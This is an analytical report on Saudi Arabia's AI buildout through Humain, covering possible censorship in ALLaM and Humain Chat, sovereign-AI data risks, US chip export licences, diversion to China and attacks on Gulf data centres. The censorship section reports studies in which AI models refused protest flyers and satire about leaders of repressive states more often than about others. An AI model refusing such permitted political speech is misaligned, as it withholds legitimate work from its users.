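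Nobody seems to have published a test of whether ALLaM or Humain Chat censors Saudi politics. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025) put 23 prompts to Humain Chat five times each and used three other AI models to score the answers. Answers to the safety prompts averaged 4.54 out of 5, and Nacar writes that the model responded appropriately to "sensitive history queries". But the safety score rewarded avoiding "harmful or prohibited content", so a chatbot that refused to discuss political prisoners could have scored well.

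A state research centre in Riyadh has tested how well AI models know official Saudi norms. In *Saudi-Alignment Benchmark*, Alhassoun, Alkhanen and colleagues (2025) found that ALLaM-7B, a smaller version of ALLaM, answered 87.0% of the test questions correctly, compared with 94.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 92.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Most of the questions concern etiquette and conduct at work or in public, so the results are weak evidence about political censorship.

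*Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a rival family of Arabic models from Abu Dhabi, rates models' answers to questions that are politically sensitive in the Arab world twice, once from a government's point of view and once from the opposition's. On controversial questions, every model, including ALLaM-7B, scored lower from the government's point of view. This is mild evidence against a strong pro-government slant in ALLaM-7B. The much larger model behind Humain Chat may behave differently, and the service could add its own filters.

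Western models have a similar problem. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten American and Chinese models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that the models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish political criticism, including Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five that don't. Some refusals cited a policy against criticising named leaders such as the crown prince, although the same models wrote flyers against others, such as Donald Trump.

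Mistral's model also refused questions about political figures most often in Arabic, according to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025). The study predates the Humain partnership by more than a year, so Saudi influence through that deal can't explain the result. Some refusals in the study meant only that a model did not recognise the person.

The Oversight Board's method would also work on Humain Chat. Researchers could ask it in Arabic for flyers and poems about Saudi leaders and about leaders elsewhere, then compare how often it refuses. They could run the same prompts on the small model, which anyone can download from the page *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview*.

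There is also a good case for building Arabic models in the region. SMEX, though critical of Gulf surveillance, argues that Western systems often misread Arabic dialects and politics, and that Meta's moderation removes too much Arabic content. Locally trained models could make fewer such mistakes, though they could still refuse to criticise the Saudi government.

### Whether a contract can bind the state

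Mistral defends its partnership as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that keeps data, models and computing under the customer's control. The deal, worth hundreds of millions of euros, starts with models for cybersecurity and voice. The Canadian AI company Cohere announced a similar partnership with Humain in July 2026, Arab News reported.

Banks and ministries have good reason not to depend on a foreign supplier that could read their data or cut off their service. Sovereign AI protects a Saudi ministry from that risk, but it does not protect citizens from how the ministry uses the AI. Mistral's announcement lists the public sector among the intended users and mentions no human rights safeguards.

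Misuse is also harder to detect when the customer controls the model. Mistral offers models with open weights, so the customer can download the model's parameters and run it on its own machines. Mistral could forbid surveillance in the contract, but it might not be able to detect a breach, and it couldn't take back a model that the customer had already copied.

Critics and the partners disagree about whether contracts and technical safeguards can restrain a state that owns the operator and controls the courts. The partners' best argument is probably that Humain would lose a lot of business if customers caught it passing their data to the state, because it sells mostly to foreign customers, needs American chips and wants to list its shares in New York.

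This argument is good for foreign companies' data but weak for Saudi dissidents, who have no contract to enforce. The state has also faced few consequences abroad for punishing them. JURIST's *Trump defends Saudi crown prince, dismisses human rights concerns* (2025) reports that Trump called the crown prince "incredible in terms of human rights" at a November 2025 meeting where the prince pledged $1 trillion in US investment.

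Encryption has the same weakness. A foreign customer can encrypt its stored data and keep the key abroad, so that Humain can hand over only unreadable files, but running an AI model on the data usually means decrypting it. Some newer chips can shield data while they process it, but an operator with physical access to the machines has more ways to attack that protection. If the customer is a ministry, it holds the key itself, so encryption doesn't keep the data from the state.

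Google could help settle the dispute by publishing its human rights assessment and the steps it says it took, and Amazon could publish any assessment of its own. Humain could disclose which customers hold their own keys and let outside auditors check. The best evidence would be regular reports from every operator on how many data requests it receives from Saudi authorities, how many it refuses and whether a court reviewed them. If the state accepted refusals over several years, that would support the partners. If Saudi rules prevented operators from publishing even the number of requests, the critics' case would be stronger, even without a documented abuse.

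## Advanced AI in the hands of an autocratic state

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, unlike scanning people's posts, which takes little computing. Humain needs US permission to buy those chips, so much of the argument over the Saudi buildout has taken place in Washington.

Critics of the chip sales have four main worries. An unelected government could gain influence over a technology that may decide military and economic power. Chinese companies could obtain the chips or use them remotely. The United States could lose computing and jobs to the Gulf, and Iran could attack the data centres. Reducing one of these risks can increase another. If US companies rent the machines, the Saudi state has less computing for its own use, but more American computing is located abroad.

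### How US policy changed

The United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have limited how many advanced chips Saudi Arabia could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Later that month, Trump announced deals in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi that involved "millions" of advanced chips, according to a letter from eight Senate Democrats (2025).

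Hours after Humain announced its plan for 600,000 Nvidia chips on 19 November 2025, the US government gave its first approval, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about 6% of that number (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them.

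The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has since overtaken Saudi Arabia in access to advanced chips. In July 2026 the United States let the UAE government and approved companies buy them without a licence, partly in return for Emirati help in the war with Iran. Saudi Arabia is not among the countries that get this treatment, according to Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

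The newest rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips in any data centre worldwide that supplies significant computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including D:4, where the United States has long placed Saudi Arabia.

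Humain may soon need another approval. Its October plan calls for 6,000 current Nvidia chips and 21,000 next-generation ones. The 2025 approval sets its limit in GB300 equivalents. If the current chips are GB300s and each next-generation chip does more than about 1.4 times the work of a GB300, the plan exceeds that limit. Any US customer that supplies its own chips could need a separate licence.

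### What 35,000 chips could do

The senators warned that the deals would help the two Gulf states "rival the United States" in AI infrastructure. They wrote that powerful AI systems could help their owners create bioweapons, launch cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance.

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A GB300 can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. If a run achieves 40% of that speed:

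35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days

Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that holds two processors. If the licence counts modules, the time falls to about 17 days.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The licensed chips could therefore complete a leading model's final training run in about a month, even though they are less than 4% of what Humain's 2030 target would require.

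But Humain is unlikely to produce such a model soon. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which Humain would have to invent, license or hire people to reproduce. A developer also needs good data and many experimental runs before the final training run. Renting half the chips to customers would double the training time to 66 days.

The Saudi state can also use advanced AI without training it. Humain can run models from partners such as Mistral, or models that anyone can download. If a US company runs its best model in a Saudi data centre, it has to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) there, and someone with access to the machines might copy them. The AI Diffusion Rule included export controls on some model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removes those controls, so US policy now focuses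 on chips.

### The stake in xAI

In early 2026, Humain also invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI, an American AI developer, as part of a $20 billion funding round, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, then acquired xAI, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares.

Humain called itself a "significant minority shareholder". It holds about 0.24% of the combined company, according to Bloomberg figures in Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI*. That gives it almost no voting power. PIF has a further indirect interest through Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's investment firm, which also holds SpaceX shares.

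The 500 MW data centre that Humain and xAI plan to build in Saudi Arabia would probably increase Saudi influence over xAI. At the 3.1 kW per chip in Humain's October plan, the centre would hold about 160,000 chips, more than four times the number approved in 2025. xAI would then depend on Humain for a lot of computing as well as some of its capital. Any board seat, right to information or priority access to models that came with the investment would matter more than the size of the stake.

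### Diversion to China

The senators wrote that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had worked with the Chinese technology company Huawei, held exercises with China's armed forces and built ties with Chinese military universities. They feared that China's military could train AI models on computers in the Gulf and use those models against American troops.

In a similar statement, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (2025), Warner, Coons and colleagues name only one company with Chinese ties, the Emirati firm G42. The evidence against G42 is of little use in judging Humain, and no public case appears to involve chips sold to Humain.

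Chip smuggling happens elsewhere. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it to the Senate in December 2026, according to AFP's *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, is accused of helping to funnel hundreds of thousands of advanced processors into China, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

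The November rule adds licence requirements for five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exports to Saudi Arabia already required licences, so its absence from the list doesn't show that its risk is lower.

A Chinese company that can rent chips doesn't need to smuggle them. The new rule applies once a data centre, or a linked group of them, gives companies from embargoed countries more computing than about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips provide. Even if a GB300 were no faster than an H100, 750 chips would be only about 2% of Humain's licensed total. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each and 40% use, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. The limit therefore blocks the training of a leading model at one site but allows smaller work. Data centre operators must also check who owns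 their customers, which is hard if a Chinese company rents through a chain of shell companies.

This objection is weaker because the US itself allows AI chip sales to China. The government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips in six months, according to a House committee cited in CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That is about 26 times Humain's allowance, though the count doesn't adjust for how powerful the chips are. Some approved shipments were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms. While such sales continue, a leak from Humain would probably add little to what China can buy directly.

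### American computing abroad

Warner and his co-signatories, who included the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also objected on economic grounds. They argued that American developers can't use chips that are sent to the Gulf, and warned that the United States could end up depending on the Gulf for AI as heavily as it now depends on Taiwan for its best chips.

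Mohammed Soliman, who studies technology and geopolitics at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues instead in a January 2026 memo that the United States must build computing capacity with partners overseas to stay ahead of China.

Whether Gulf data centers add to total computing capacity or displace American capacity depends on what is in short supply. If chips are scarce, each one sent to Saudi Arabia is one fewer for the United States, and the total doesn't grow. Gulf sites do add capacity if American developers can get chips but not enough electricity or building permits. The senators' letter cites a chip shortage in early 2025, when Nvidia had sold its newest processors many months ahead.

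The 35,000 licensed chips are too few to make the United States dependent on Saudi Arabia. The risk would become serious if American companies relied on gigawatts of Saudi computing capacity for services they could not quickly move elsewhere.

### War

On 28 February 2026, Iran responded to US and Israeli strikes by firing ballistic missiles at targets in six Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia, according to Marks's *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE the next morning and that debris damaged a third in Bahrain. An Iranian news agency then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Amazon and Nvidia, both partners of Humain.

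The strikes disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out that an attacker can take a whole site offline by destroying some of the cooling units, without hitting the computers themselves (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

Soliman (2026) is more optimistic in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*. By 6 May, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, of which 150 missiles and 253 drones got through. Soliman concludes that defending data centres is "eminently feasible".

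Stopping 95% of drones is less reassuring for a single valuable site. Suppose that each drone aimed at a campus has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 14 drones hits is then:

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%

Soliman estimates that a gigawatt of computing costs $30 billion to $50 billion, so an attacker could threaten a very expensive target with a few cheap weapons. Defences around the site could make an attack less likely to succeed, but they would add to the cost.

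Amin has said that Humain holds more than 200 plots of land and relies on several fibre-optic routes, according to DigiTimes. Having many sites would help keep a cloud service running, since customers' work can move from one to another. It helps less with training, which works best when the chips are close together. Soliman recommends against putting gigawatts in one place, but Humain plans a 6 GW campus.

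Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer, paused all its Middle East investments after an attack damaged one of its facilities, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*. Soliman, however, expects Gulf governments to keep investing because they plan over decades rather than for quarterly results. That seems plausible for PIF, but Humain also needs foreign tenants and lenders, who can go elsewhere.

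### The case for selling

The Commerce Department defends the approvals as a way to promote "continued American AI dominance". Soliman's memo argues that if Saudi data centres run on American chips and software, American companies gain a base from which to serve Asia and Africa, and the kingdom has less reason to buy from China. It adds that the United States can attach security conditions to each sale.

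Supporters add that China would supply the chips if the United States refused. Warner and colleagues replied in 2025 that China made fewer chips in total than the Gulf deals offered, and that its chips were worse. China's large purchases of American chips support this argument, since a country with plenty of equivalent chips would have less need to import them.

Their reply is weaker for small orders because they were comparing China's output with the huge May 2025 announcements. China might have been able to spare enough chips for a system as powerful as 35,000 GB300s, and weaker chips would also be good enough to run many existing models. A US refusal would probably have slowed Humain's largest plans without preventing the Saudi state from using AI.

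The argument about leverage is stronger. Washington can't easily take back chips that Humain has installed, and they can run for years. But better chips come out often, and Humain needs hundreds of thousands more to meet its targets, so it has a lot to lose if Washington refuses to approve more. The November rule also covers installed chips, so a data centre needs a licence if it later starts to supply significant computing to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

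It is less clear that Washington would use this leverage. The UAE went from its first approval for G42 to licence-free access in eight months. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that this left no more room for debate within the administration. Inquisitr, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department delayed limits on remote access for a year, partly because its secretary feared trade tensions with China. The Democratic senators also alleged that Trump had a personal interest in the deals, because Saudi and Emirati funds had bought his family's cryptocurrencies.

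Congress may reduce the administration's discretion. After Huang announced his resignation from Nvidia in November 2026, Schumer urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills. Hancock reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee, called for export controls in the annual defence bill. The original version of one proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported chips are.

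### Who controls the machines

Both sides often speak of "Saudi compute" as if one party controlled it. In practice, control is split.

| Party | What it controls | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners (PIF and Aramco) | Humain's management, spending and choice of customers | The need for US chips and foreign revenue |
| Operator (Humain at its own sites) | Power, networks and physical access | Licence conditions and customers' encryption |
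| Tenant (such as xAI) | The models and software it runs | Dependence on the operator; Saudi law |
| Licensing state (the United States) | Future sales and some uses of installed chips | Limited ability to see or stop what happens on site |

Under ordinary conditions, the tenant has the most control because it decides what the chips do. For example, the unnamed US customer in Humain's October plan would take 50 of the 84 MW, leaving at most 34 MW for the Saudi state. Defenders of the sales mostly base their arguments on these conditions. Critics worry about a crisis, in which the Saudi state could send police to the building and the United States could do little immediately except cut off support and future sales.

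The licence terms would show how well the United States has prepared for both. The Middle East Institute memo favours the sales but also calls for Washington to publish its security requirements. The most useful terms would cover unannounced inspections, the share of chips reserved for US tenants, who has administrator access, and what happens to the machines if Humain breaks the rules.

Inspectors could then compare the serial numbers of installed chips with shipping records, check who ultimately owns each large customer and review logs for undeclared training runs. The evidence would favour the defenders if Humain passed inspections for several years and turned away Chinese customers that tried to rent above the limit. The critics would be right about leverage if the Commerce Department approved Humain's next order even after the company had refused or failed inspections.
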